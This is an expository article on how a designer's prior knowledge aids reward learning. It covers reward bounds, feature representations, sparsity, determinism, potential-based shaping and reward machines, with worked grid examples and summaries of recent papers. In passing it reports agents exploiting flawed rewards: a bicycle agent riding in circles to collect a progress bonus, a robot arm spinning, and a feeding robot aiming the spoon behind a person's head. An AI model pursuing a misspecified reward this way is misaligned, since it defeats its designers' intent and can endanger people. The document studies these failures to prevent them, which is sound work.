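# Prior Knowledge in Reward Learning: State Representations, Reward Bounds, Sparsity and Determinism

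## What a designer can know about a reward before learning it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by acting and receiving numerical rewards, which define the task. An Atari game supplies these rewards as a score, but answering emails or running a business has no built-in score. For such tasks, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposes learning a reward function from a user's feedback, then training an agent to collect as much of that reward as it can. Estimating the reward function from data is called reward learning. It starts with little data and a vast number of candidate reward functions, and a designer who already knows something about the reward can rule out many of them before any data arrive.

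### States, rewards and value

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one step, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

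Suppose a designer divides the floor of a robot's room into a 10 by 10 grid of positions, and the room has 10 lighting conditions, from full daylight to darkness. A state is a position together with a lighting condition, so there are 1,000 states. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that reward depends on the state and not on the action.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the average, over all chance outcomes, of the discounted return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. An optimal policy is one with the highest value. In *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, Dai (2022) interprets discounting as a process that stops at each step with probability 1 − γ and whose rewards are added up without discounting. With γ = 0.9, such a process lasts ten steps on average, so a robot that earns 1 at every step has a value of 10. Errors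 add up in the same way, so if a learned reward function is off by 0.1 in every state, the value it implies for a policy can be off by 1, which may be enough to rank a worse policy above a better one.

### Labels, demonstrations and comparisons

The most direct data are reward labels, which are observed reward values for single states that come from a person or an instrument. Labels can be expensive. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a clinical trial, where each label is a patient outcome measured with a costly medical test.

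Demonstrations are less direct evidence of a reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner watches someone act, assumes that the person is pursuing a reward, and infers what that reward is. However, many different rewards, including one that is zero everywhere, would make the same behaviour optimal.

In a comparison, a person watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. A common model of such choices allows for mistakes. If the two stretches have returns G₁ and G₂, the person prefers the second with probability

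exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where β measures how reliable the person is. With β = 1, a walk worth 1 beats a walk worth 0 about 73% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99% of the time. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that if choices follow this formula exactly, unlimited comparisons of stretches of every length fix the reward of every transition that can occur. Oddly, a person who never made a mistake would reveal less. Doubling every reward changes none of that person's choices, so the scale of the reward stays open, whereas under the formula the frequency of mistakes shows how close two returns are. The result leans heavily on the exact form of the noise, and real people may not oblige.

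A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out, possibly up to a harmless change such as an added constant. Skalse and colleagues observe that when the reward is not identifiable, researchers have commonly added assumptions until only one reward remains. Assumptions also matter when the reward is identifiable, because the available data is always limited.

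### Four kinds of knowledge

The designer may know which features of the state matter. A state representation φ is a map from states to a smaller set of features, and it determines reward if states with equal features always have equal reward. In the grid, the map from a state to its position does this if lighting doesn't affect the reward. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) uses such maps in simulated control tasks. The features are the two coordinates for a point mass in a maze, and forward speed, torso height and torso orientation for a walking figure. The reward may be any function of those features, so the designer assumes only that nothing else in the state matters.

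Reward bounds, written r_min and r_max, are the lowest and highest values a reward can take. Much of the theory assumes they are known. Dai calls it important to assume that rewards lie in a known interval, by convention often [0,1]. A learned reward function may not stay within such an interval. Leike and colleagues note that the usual neural networks extrapolate linearly far from their training data, so the estimated reward goes to plus or minus infinity as inputs become more extreme.

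A sparse reward is zero, or at its minimum, in all but a few states. For example, a robot that only has to find the charging point has a sparse reward. "Sparse" can also describe how rarely a reward changes over time, as in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025), which considers time-varying rewards that change infrequently.

Finally, the designer may know that the reward, the transitions, or both are deterministic. A deterministic reward is always the same for a given state and action, and deterministic transitions always lead from a given state and action to the same next state. Either can hold without the other. For example, a robot on a slippery floor may slide unpredictably even though each position has a fixed reward. If the learner can request a label for any state, only the determinism of the reward affects the number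 of labels it needs. If the robot must travel to a state before it can be labeled, deterministic transitions also help, because the robot can then get there on purpose.

### How many labels the grid needs

Begin with bounds alone. The labels are noisy but independent, each lies between 0 and 1, and the learner estimates the mean reward of each state by averaging its labels. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits the chance that an average of n such labels misses the true mean by ε or more. That chance is at most 2·exp(−2nε²/(r_max − r_min)²). Requiring it to be no larger than δ and solving for n gives

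n ≥ (r_max − r_min)² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The right-hand side is then 184.4, so 185 labels per state are enough, or 185,000 for the whole grid. This figure is cautious because it covers every distribution on the interval. The most variable labels the interval allows are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and even for these the usual normal approximation gives about 97 per state.

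The number of labels needed grows with the square of the width of the reward range. A designer who knows only that rewards lie in [−1,1] needs 738 labels per state, instead of the 185 needed for [0,1]. This holds even if every label falls between 0 and 1, because the guarantee has to cover every distribution the designer has not excluded. Without a bound or some other limit on the distribution's tails, no finite number of labels works for every distribution. Suppose a label is 1,000,000 once in a million times and 0 otherwise. The mean is 1, but 185 labels will almost certainly all be 0, and for any larger number of labels, a rarer and larger reward would cause the same failure. A limit on the variance can replace a bound. If the designer knows only that the variance is at most 0.25, Chebyshev's inequality, which is cruder than Hoeffding's, guarantees the same accuracy with 500 labels per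 state rather than 185.

If position alone determines reward, labels taken at one position under ten kinds of light all measure the same quantity, so the learner can pool them. That leaves 100 quantities to estimate and 18,500 labels to collect.

If rewards are also deterministic and the labels are exact, the learner needs only one label per position, or 100 for the whole grid. The reward bounds no longer matter, because the learner doesn't have to average labels. If a person scores the same position 0.6 one day and 0.7 the next, the labels are noisy even though the reward is fixed, and the learner has to average them again.

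How much it helps to know that a reward is sparse depends a good deal on the form of the data. Suppose exactly one of the 100 positions is rewarding. If the learner labels positions one at a time, in the worst case the first 99 have no reward, which identifies the last without a label, so sparsity saves only one label. It saves far more when the learner can ask yes/no questions about sets of positions, such as whether the rewarding position is in the left half of the room. Each answer roughly halves the candidates, leaving at most 50, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, so seven questions are enough. A comparison can answer such a question. If someone watches one walk through the left half and another through the right, and prefers the first, the learner can infer that the rewarding position is in the left half.

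The Hoeffding counts give 95% confidence for each state separately, so on average up to 50 of the 1,000 estimates could still miss by more than 0.1. A designer who wants 95% confidence that all the estimates are within 0.1 can divide δ by the number of estimates. The labels needed per state grow only logarithmically with that number, so they rise from 185 to 530, a factor of about three.

| Known in advance | Labels needed, 95% confidence for each estimate | Labels needed, 95% confidence for all estimates together |
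|---|---|---|
| Rewards lie in [−1,1] | 738,000 | 2,120,000 |
| Rewards lie in [0,1] | 185,000 | 530,000 |
| Rewards lie in [0,1]; position determines reward | 18,500 | 41,500 |
| Position determines reward; rewards are deterministic | 100 | 100 |
| The same, and exactly one position is rewarding | at most 99, or 7 yes/no questions | at most 99, or 7 yes/no questions |

The last two rows involve no chance, so their answers are certain, provided that the facts are true.

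### Constraints and priors

A designer can give a learner any of these facts as a hard constraint or as a prior. A hard constraint rules out every reward function that violates it. A prior is a probability distribution over reward functions that the learner starts with before seeing any data, and it can make a reward function improbable without ruling it out.

Suppose the designer expects the one rewarding position, a charging point, to be in the top row of the grid. If the designer treats this as a constraint, ten candidates remain, and the learner needs at most nine labels to identify the right one. But if the charging point is elsewhere, all nine labels show no reward, and the learner wrongly assigns the reward to the tenth position by elimination. The designer could instead treat the expectation as a prior, with 90% of the probability spread evenly over the top row and 10% over the other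 90 positions. The learner then labels the top row first and moves on if it finds nothing. If the prior is accurate, the learner needs between 10 and 11 labels on average, compared with about 50 without any prior knowledge, though the worst case is still 99.

The difference is just as clear with noisy labels. Suppose a position earns 1 in daylight and 0 in the dark, and the designer has imposed the constraint that lighting is irrelevant. The pooled average then converges to the fraction of labels collected in daylight, and more labels only make this wrong estimate more precise. A learner with a prior that favoured position-only rewards could drop the assumption if the labels showed that lighting matters. Misspecification means that a supplied assumption is false of the true reward, and a learner cannot recover from it when the assumption is a constraint.

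*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a study of robots that learn from human teaching, uses both a hard constraint and a prior. The reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s), and the weight vector w is constrained to have length at most 1. If the feature vector also has length at most 1, this constraint keeps the reward within [−1,1]. When the teaching data leave the weights of some features uncertain, the method corrects the resulting distribution over weights to form an "informed prior" and directs the person's attention to these gaps in later comparisons.

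Sparsity can also be expressed as a prior. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) builds random reward functions by drawing a number k, then k goal states from the data, then a weight for each goal, with zero reward everywhere else. A designer who gives larger values of k a small probability treats rewards with many goals as unlikely but possible. Shehab and colleagues also call their assumption of infrequent change a prior, although it assigns no probabilities. Their method selects a reward with the fewest changes among those that fit the behaviour.

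A prior is not necessarily safer than a hard constraint. A prior that gives zero probability to lighting-dependent rewards rules them out just as a constraint would, and even a softer prior largely determines the inferred reward when there is little data. Leike and colleagues raise this point about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a user and an agent begin with a shared prior over the user's reward. The method's performance depends on the quality of that prior, so the designer must specify a prior instead of a reward.

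### Shaping as advice

Sometimes the designer's knowledge is about how to do the task: the robot should generally head for the far corner, say. Potential-based shaping is a way to pass on such advice. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising each state is, and every step from a state s to a state s′ then earns an extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that this addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may produce worse policies unless one knows more about the MDP.

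In the grid, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the charging point, with γ = 0.9. From five steps away, a step closer earns 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4, a step further away earns −0.4, and standing still earns 0.5. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains why the reward for standing still does not encourage the robot to loiter. When the discounted shaping rewards along a path are added up, the intermediate potentials cancel, and after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows, leaving a total that depends only on the starting state. A robot that walks straight to the charging point and stays there collects 1.4 + 1.17 + 0.97 + 0.80 + 0.66 = 5, and one that never moves collects the same total from the infinite sum 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + …. Since every policy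 gains the same amount from a given starting state, the ranking of policies by value does not change.

Tasks that end need one more condition, because a leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) could depend on when and where the agent stopped. Designers usually remove this term by setting the potential of every terminal state to zero. Bonuses without the potential form lack this protection. Bahrpeyma recalls a 1998 bicycle simulation by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a reward for progress led the agent to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly without reaching the goal.

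The potential does not have to be right. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the ranking of policies stays the same whatever potential the designer picks. If the designer had put the charging point in the wrong corner, the robot might waste time there early on, but the best policy would still be the one that reaches the real charging point. A false constraint can do more harm because it can rule out the right answer.

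It is harder to say how much time good advice saves. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that adds the potential to its starting Q-values. Q-values are the running estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. Shaping is thus a first guess about value, which experience overwrites. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the benefit of shaping depends on the starting Q-values and the task's own rewards, and derives a shift of the potential that increases this benefit. In the grid, adding 5 to every potential lowers every shaping reward by 0.5. Standing still five steps from the charging point then earns nothing, and the preferences among states do not change.

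Dai proves a limit on how much shaping can help when the agent maximises average reward without discounting. In this setting, the difficulty of an MDP depends on how much reward an agent must forgo to get between the worst-case pair of states. In a large class of MDPs, shaping can at most halve or double that amount. The result applies to algorithms whose guarantees scale with this amount, and Dai allows that shaping might help more in other settings. Dai also notes that a carelessly chosen potential can push rewards outside their known bounds, as happens with the step worth 1.4 in the grid. A designer who knows that the true reward lies in [0,1] therefore can't assume the same range for the shaped reward.

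All these guarantees assume that shaping adds to the true reward, which is usually unavailable in reward learning. Bahrpeyma distinguishes shaping from methods that replace the task's reward with a learned one, and limits the shaping theorem to rewards that are added to the task's own. Shaping a learned reward preserves the ranking of policies under that reward, including any mistakes. Advice about where to go can therefore speed up the training that follows reward learning, but it cannot make up for a wrong reward estimate.

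## Rewards that depend only on chosen features of the state

With a fixed amount of data, a learner usually estimates a reward function more accurately when it has fewer numbers to estimate. The most common way to cut them down is a linear model,

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

The designer supplies the features φ₁ to φₖ, each measuring one aspect of the state, and the learner fits the weights w₁ to wₖ. A table of rewards for 1,000 states has 1,000 unknowns, while a linear model with four features has only four, regardless of the number of states. Four exact reward labels are enough to solve for the weights, provided that no labeled state's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others.

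The model also suits comparisons. Without discounting, a walk's return is the same weighted sum applied to the walk's feature totals, so a choice between two walks depends only on how their totals differ.

A linear model assumes that reward is a weighted sum of the features in φ, which is a stronger assumption than that φ determines reward. The two coordinates of a grid position determine any reward that depends only on position, but a weighted sum of them can only rise or fall steadily across the room, so it cannot make a charging point in the middle worth more than everything around it. The designer can fix this by adding the distance to the charging point as a feature, and the learner then only needs to give it a negative weight. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) cites a similar argument, made by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, that linear rewards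 are generally sufficient because any nonlinearity can be built into the features.

### A grid with three unknown rewards

The simplest features record what type of state the agent is in. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses a small grid with a goal worth 100, neutral cells worth −1, and cells of mud, water and lava. The learner knows everything except the rewards of mud, water and lava. In the linear model, each of these three types has a feature that equals 1 on its own cells and 0 elsewhere, and the feature's weight is the type's unknown reward. The prior for each weight is uniform between −100 and 0.

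If a person could label cells directly, with noisy labels between 0 and 1, the three types would need 555 labels, using the earlier figure of 185 per quantity, whatever the size of the grid. Bajgar and colleagues instead use demonstrations from an imperfect expert. The expert picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards.

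Suppose the direct route to the goal crosses one mud cell, and a detour around it takes four extra steps. Without discounting, the detour is worthwhile only if the penalty for mud is greater than 5. An expert who takes the detour therefore gives evidence about every mud cell in the grid. The evidence is weak, however, because the prior probability of a penalty greater than 5 was already 95%. A demonstration is more informative when it starts in a cell where the expert's choice is hard to predict without knowing the reward.

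Bajgar and colleagues choose each starting cell by calculating how much information the learner can expect to gain there. One version is meant to gain information about the rewards, and another about regret, which here means the value the learner's policy would lose compared with the best policy. These aims can differ, because a learner that has learned to avoid lava doesn't need to learn exactly how bad it is. On this grid, both versions learned an optimal policy within 10 steps in all 16 random instances.

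With an older rule, which starts demonstrations where the expert's actions seem most random, the learner learned nothing useful. The grid contains a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. Every action there is equally good, so the expert's choices stay random however much the learner knows, and every demonstration started in the jail.

Bajgar and colleagues also tested grids in which every cell had its own random reward. On a 10 by 10 grid of this kind, their best method took about 50 queries to reach zero regret. That is slower, as expected with 100 unknowns instead of three, but the experiments also differ in other ways. For instance, each query on the larger grid returned a single action instead of a whole demonstration, so the difference in query counts does not measure the value of knowing the types.

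### Weights that the demonstrations leave open

Even when a reward has only a few weights, the data may not determine all of them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have found it too hard to control everything at once. A standard learner gives distance to the laptop a weight near zero, as if the person didn't care about it.

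Their model of the person shows why the demonstrations cannot settle the matter. The probability of a demonstrated trajectory τ is proportional to

exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(τ)),

where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory and βᵢ is the attention the person paid to it. Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the probabilities. A person who doesn't care about the laptop (w = 0) and a person who cares but wasn't attending to it (β = 0) produce the same distribution of demonstrations, and collecting more of them under the same conditions won't help. Merker and colleagues call such a feature underspecified.

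Their method uses variance to find underspecified features. A feature's total should be similar across demonstrations if the demonstrator consistently controls it, and should vary widely otherwise. But raw variances mean little, because features such as centimetres from a laptop and degrees of tilt have different natural spreads. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate policies that pursue many different rewards, some with a given feature and some without it, and record how much the feature varies in each case. The method then picks the set of underspecified features that best explains the observed variances, after considering every possible set. Eight features give 256 sets, and each further feature doubles the number. A language model supplies a prior about which features matter to the task, because irrelevant features also vary widely and asking about them would waste the person's time.

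Merker and colleagues then ask the person for more demonstrations that attend to the neglected features. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same team points out that this returns the hardest part of the job to someone who has already struggled with it, and has the robot ask for comparisons instead. The method begins with a Gaussian distribution over the weights, fitted to the demonstrations, and edits it feature by feature:

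- If the demonstrations covered a feature well, its weight keeps the estimate and the uncertainty they gave it.
- If a feature is underspecified, the distribution over its weight becomes flat, which discards the misleading evidence that the person was indifferent.
- If a feature is irrelevant, its weight is held close to zero. The language model votes ten times on whether the feature matters, and the hold is tighter when more of the votes call it irrelevant.

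The robot next looks for the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reveal most about the weights. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns underspecified features, so the robot tends to pick pairs that differ in those features. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

The simulations used two scenes, each with four features that mattered and four distractors, and started from ten simulated demonstrations in which one or two of the relevant features were underspecified. The score was the true reward of the trajectories that the learner ranked highest. Averaged over 20 configurations, the edited prior beat standard preference learning by 13.0% after five comparisons and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons, in a scene where the arm had to keep a utensil away from a person and avoid pointing it at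 them, and the demonstrations had left both features underspecified. The gains came from the edits, since the unedited Gaussian did worse than the standard method. When the method wrongly judged a well-demonstrated feature to be underspecified, it discarded a good estimate and had to recover it through comparisons.

When only one feature was underspecified, explanations telling people where to look made performance rise quickly and then decline. The weight vector's length is capped at 1, so a weight of 0.9 on laptop distance limits the combined length of the other weights to at most 0.44. Answers that concern only the laptop don't show how to balance it against the other features. The obvious fix is to direct the person's attention to more features as the robot learns, which the team leaves to future work.

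In a user study, twelve people answered ten comparisons per task. The edited prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, by similar amounts, and using both worked best. Participants found comparisons easier with explanations, but did not significantly prefer having them. Some disliked judging one feature in isolation, and one was unsure "how much to prioritize" it over the others. The study supplied the correct list of underspecified features and began from simulated demonstrations, so it supports the method of questioning but does not show that neglected features can be detected from human teaching.

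The team also tested the learned rewards on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stand-in for a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the knife still passed substantially closer to it after ten standard comparisons than it did with the new method. The stove feature measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the gripper could pass close to the stove's edge and still register as far away, a problem that no choice of weight can correct.

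### Writing the features down first

Everything so far takes the list of features as given. Two methods from 2026 help a designer to write it.

Shi and Knox start from the designer's goals and keep asking why each one matters. For a self-driving car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they help "minimize time", which the designer can measure as trip duration. This usually produces a list with more variables than the reward needs. To shorten it, the designer draws a diagram of which variables cause which others. A variable is covered if it is on the chosen list or if all its direct causes are covered.

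Suppose passenger discomfort has only two causes, jerky driving and cabin temperature. Measuring both covers discomfort, so the designer can use two sensors instead of a passenger survey. If the survey costs 10 and the sensors cost 3 together, the sensors are the better choice. Shi and Knox prove that finding the cheapest cover is equivalent to minimum cut, a standard network problem that computers solve quickly even for large diagrams. But coverage alone does not make a linear reward adequate. For example, discomfort might jump once the cabin passes 30 degrees, and a weighted sum of jerk and temperature cannot express that jump.

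The weights then come from comparisons of invented outcomes, such as a faster trip against a cheaper one. Each answer rules out every weight vector on one side of a plane, and the method places the next plane through the middle of the region that remains. The number of questions grows as n·log(nR/ε), where n is the number of features, R the size of the starting region and ε the tolerated error. For example, dividing the possible values of four weights, each between 0 and 1, into boxes 0.01 wide gives 100 million boxes, and 27 perfect halvings would single out one. The method needs reliable answers, because each answer is a hard constraint and a single mistake can permanently exclude the true weights. Shi and Knox offer proofs but no experiments.

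*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that uses language models to choose and write the features. One model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. From a description of the task and of what the agent can observe, they together produce a short list of features and write each one as a Python function. For setting pandemic restrictions, the list might include the share of the population in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. The stakeholder model also gives a likely minimum and maximum for each feature's total over a whole run.

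EARS creates imagined trajectories to compare by drawing a total for each feature at random between its minimum and maximum. Each trajectory is just a list of these totals, with no states or actions. From many such draws, EARS selects a pair on which the reward functions still under consideration disagree most, considering only pairs that differ in at most two features. A person or a language model chooses the better one, and the answers determine the weights. A designer can therefore learn a reward for a hospital or a motorway without first trying out bad policies there.

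The ranges do not bound the reward, so if a real epidemic exceeds the stated maximum for critical cases, the learned reward keeps falling. A poor range still does some harm. A range that is far too wide fills the comparisons with impossible epidemics, while one that is too narrow leaves out the disasters people feel most strongly about. The learner then has to extrapolate to those disasters, which works only to the extent that the true reward is linear.

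Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored each learned reward by how closely its ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In a simulator of insulin treatment, where the true reward put health risks first, a language model that wrote the reward directly from a realistic description scored 0.27. EARS, which used a language model to answer the comparisons, scored 0.85 with the same description. A more detailed description did not help the direct approach, which scored 0.21 against 0.84 for EARS. EARS had no advantage when the goal was easy to state. On a traffic task whose true reward was average speed, direct writing from the detailed description scored 1.00 and EARS scored 0.97. On a traffic reward that also valued safe distances, EARS did worse than direct writing when both used the realistic description.

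These averages come from only three runs each. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also report good results with answers derived from the true reward. The true reward cannot score an imagined trajectory, so they fitted a substitute to the ranking of the same 500 trajectories that they used for evaluation, which made the test easier. They have not tried the method with human judges, who may find it hard to compare outcomes that could never happen.

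### Omitted features and irrelevant ones

However the designer arrives at φ, it can leave out something that matters or include something that doesn't.

Omitting a feature can make the true reward impossible to represent, as the position-only assumption did when lighting mattered. Suppose that the grid has shallow mud, worth −2, and deep mud, worth −50, and that φ records only "mud". With equal numbers of labels from each, the learner estimates −26 for all mud, which is wrong for both types. The robot will take a detour of ten extra steps around shallow mud, receiving −11 instead of −2. It will also wade through deep mud, receiving −50, when a detour of forty extra steps would have given −41, so each choice lowers its total reward by 9.

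Demonstrations can at least reveal that something is missing from the features. An expert who crosses one mud cell to save four steps, but walks thirty extra steps to avoid another, is acting as if the penalty for a mud cell were both less than 5 and more than 31. No single weight makes both choices likely. *Asking Smarter Questions* cites several earlier methods that look for this pattern. They check how well the rewards the robot can represent explain the person's input, and flag input that none of them explains. The check is not conclusive, because the expert's carelessness could also explain the contradiction. A small β models a careless expert, and if β is small enough, any behaviour is plausible under any reward.

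One way to guard against omissions is to include every feature that might matter. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In three simulated robot tasks, they added any missing information needed to compute the true reward to the robot's usual observations. They then trained neural networks, which are not restricted to weighted sums, to learn the reward from 52,326 comparisons per task, using the true reward to generate the answers. Finally, they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

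| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards predicted new comparisons well but still produced bad policies. Poor policy training cannot explain this, because in the reaching task the failing policy scored 45.0 on the learned reward, while the successful one scored only 3.4. The robot had learned to fold its arm and spin, behaviour that the learned reward overrated.

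In the feeding task, for example, let d be the signed distance from the spoon to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it, and let the true reward be −|d|. Nearly all the training trajectories approach from the front, where d and |d| are equal, so the linear model w₁|d| + w₂d fits the data equally well with weights (−1, 0), (0, −1) or anything in between. A spoon 0.2 behind the mouth should get −0.2, but with weights (0, −1) it gets +0.2, more than the 0 it gets at the mouth. The simulated robot learned a similar reward and moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

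New comparisons drawn from the same kind of trajectories cannot expose this error, because d and |d| are equal on those trajectories too. The error appears only when optimizing the reward takes a policy outside the region those trajectories cover. Tien and colleagues found that even rewards with over 99% test accuracy sometimes led to bad policies, and that raising accuracy occasionally made the policy worse.

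They also removed irrelevant features from the reaching task, where the true reward depends only on distance to the target and a penalty for large actions. Removing all the joint angles and velocities improved performance greatly. When some were left in, performance fell almost in proportion to how many remained. Hiding relevant features can also hurt performance.

Later work treats the problem as general. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" and relates it to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin. Tien and colleagues explain that such an agent fails even though it receives the true reward throughout training. In reward confusion, by contrast, the learned reward is itself wrong, so even an agent that optimized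 it perfectly would pursue the wrong goal.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives an example in which a robot sees people keep coffee away from a laptop and learns to avoid laptops, although the people wanted to keep liquids away from anything water can damage. The experiments use linear rewards and keep the learned weights fixed. A language model infers the purpose of the demonstrations and decides which object in a new scene corresponds to the laptop, and the method then applies the learned reward as if that object were a laptop. In four simulated tasks with over 50 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by the similarity of their names. The method in effect replaces φ after training, and it depends on the language model inferring the purpose correctly.

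In the simulations in *Asking Smarter Questions*, holding the weights of irrelevant features near zero was enough to improve on standard preference learning, though the full method improved on it more. A prior can therefore give some protection against irrelevant features even if the designer doesn't delete any of them.

Including an irrelevant feature is easier to correct than omitting a relevant one. Training on data in which the irrelevant feature varies independently of the relevant ones will push its weight towards zero. For example, a few approaches from behind the head would have separated d from |d|. To correct an omission, someone has to add the missing feature. This is a reason to include doubtful features, but only if the designer can also collect data that distinguishes them, since 52,326 comparisons without such variation were not enough.

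### Tasks that need a memory

Sometimes no feature of the current state determines the reward. Suppose a robot must fetch a key and then open a door, and the state records only its position. Arriving at the door earns 1 if the robot has already visited the key and 0 otherwise, so the same state can have two different rewards. A designer could make the reward depend on the entire history, but with four possible moves per step, there are about a trillion histories of 20 steps.

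A reward machine stores only the part of the history that matters. It is a small automaton, with a handful of memory states and rules for moving between them when certain events occur. For the key and the door:

| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Robot reaches the key | Has key | 0 |
| No key | Robot reaches the door | No key | 0 |
| Has key | Robot reaches the door | Finished | 1 |

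Any other event leaves the memory unchanged and earns nothing. Position and memory state together determine the reward, so the task is an ordinary MDP again and standard learning algorithms apply. With 100 positions, there are 200 combinations of position and memory state before the robot finishes. In effect, the machine adds one feature to φ, computed from past events. If the state had recorded whether the robot was carrying the key, the machine would have been unnecessary.

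The designer has to supply the list of events and a way of detecting them, and real detectors make mistakes. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) shows how to learn a reward machine and use it when detection is noisy. Even a small error rate can make detections unreliable when the event is rare. Suppose the key lies in one of the 100 cells, and a detector is right 99% of the time, whether or not the key is there. In 10,000 visits spread evenly over the grid, the detector will fire about 99 times at the key and about 99 times elsewhere, so a detection means only a 50% chance that the robot has found the key. Parac and colleagues work through a similar case, with two coffee machines in a grid of 108 cells, and get 65%.

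Their method, Prob-IRM, has the agent keep a probability for each memory state. After one key detection, the robot assigns 50% each to "no key" and "has key". If an equally unreliable door detector then fires, the chance that the robot has finished is about 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. That leaves 25% for "has key" and 50% for "no key". The reward for the step is the rise in the probability of having finished, here 0.25, minus any rise in the probability of having failed for good. The agent bases its actions on these probabilities as well as its position, so it can learn to return for the key when it is unsure. The method also adds potential-based shaping rewards. Memory states closer to the finish have a higher potential, and the method averages these potentials using the same probabilities.

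To learn the machine, Parac and colleagues assume that the agent observes with certainty whether each run ended in success, ended in irreversible failure or was left unfinished. From each noisy record of events, the method draws ten possible versions of what happened. A logic-programming system called ILASP then searches for a simple machine that assigns the right ending to as many versions as possible. Each wrong ending adds a penalty, so ILASP can ignore an unlikely record instead of making the machine more complicated to fit a detector error. When the current machine's predicted endings differ too much from the real ones, the method learns a new machine. The rewards are fixed in advance at 1, −1 and 0, so the system learns only the structure of the task. If the event list leaves out something that matters, no machine built on that list can express the task, just as no weight could separate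 shallow mud from deep.

The main experiments varied the detector for the first required event so that its detections were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. In a grid-world office, the agent had to fetch coffee and deliver it, a task with the same structure as the key and the door. Prob-IRM learned to complete this task consistently at all three noise levels. It ended up as good as an agent given a correct handwritten machine, but took longer because it had to find the machine first. An older method that treats every detection as correct did well without noise and much worse with it. A neural network with a general-purpose memory never completed the task consistently, even with perfect detectors. It did learn two of three tasks in a world of moving balls, but more slowly than Prob-IRM.

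When all the relevant detectors were noisy, the learned machine beat the handwritten one. The correct machine for the coffee task lets an agent finish in a single step if coffee and office seem to occur together. Noisy detectors therefore add a little probability to the "finished" state at every step, which eventually ends the run too early. The learned machine accumulated that probability more slowly. A machine that describes the task exactly is thus not always the best one to use with noisy detectors.

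When detections were correct 80% of the time, agents did well on tasks that required visiting up to three places in order, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. If the detector has an independent 80% chance of getting each event right, it gets all five right in only about a third of runs, even without false alarms, so the learner has few clean examples for working out the sequence.

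## What knowing the range of rewards is worth in exploration

A designer may know the lowest and highest possible reward without knowing which features produce them. In the grid, knowing this range determined how many labels the learner needed, and every label took the same effort to get. An agent that learns by acting gives up reward to gather data, because each turn it uses to try a poor option could have gone to a good one.

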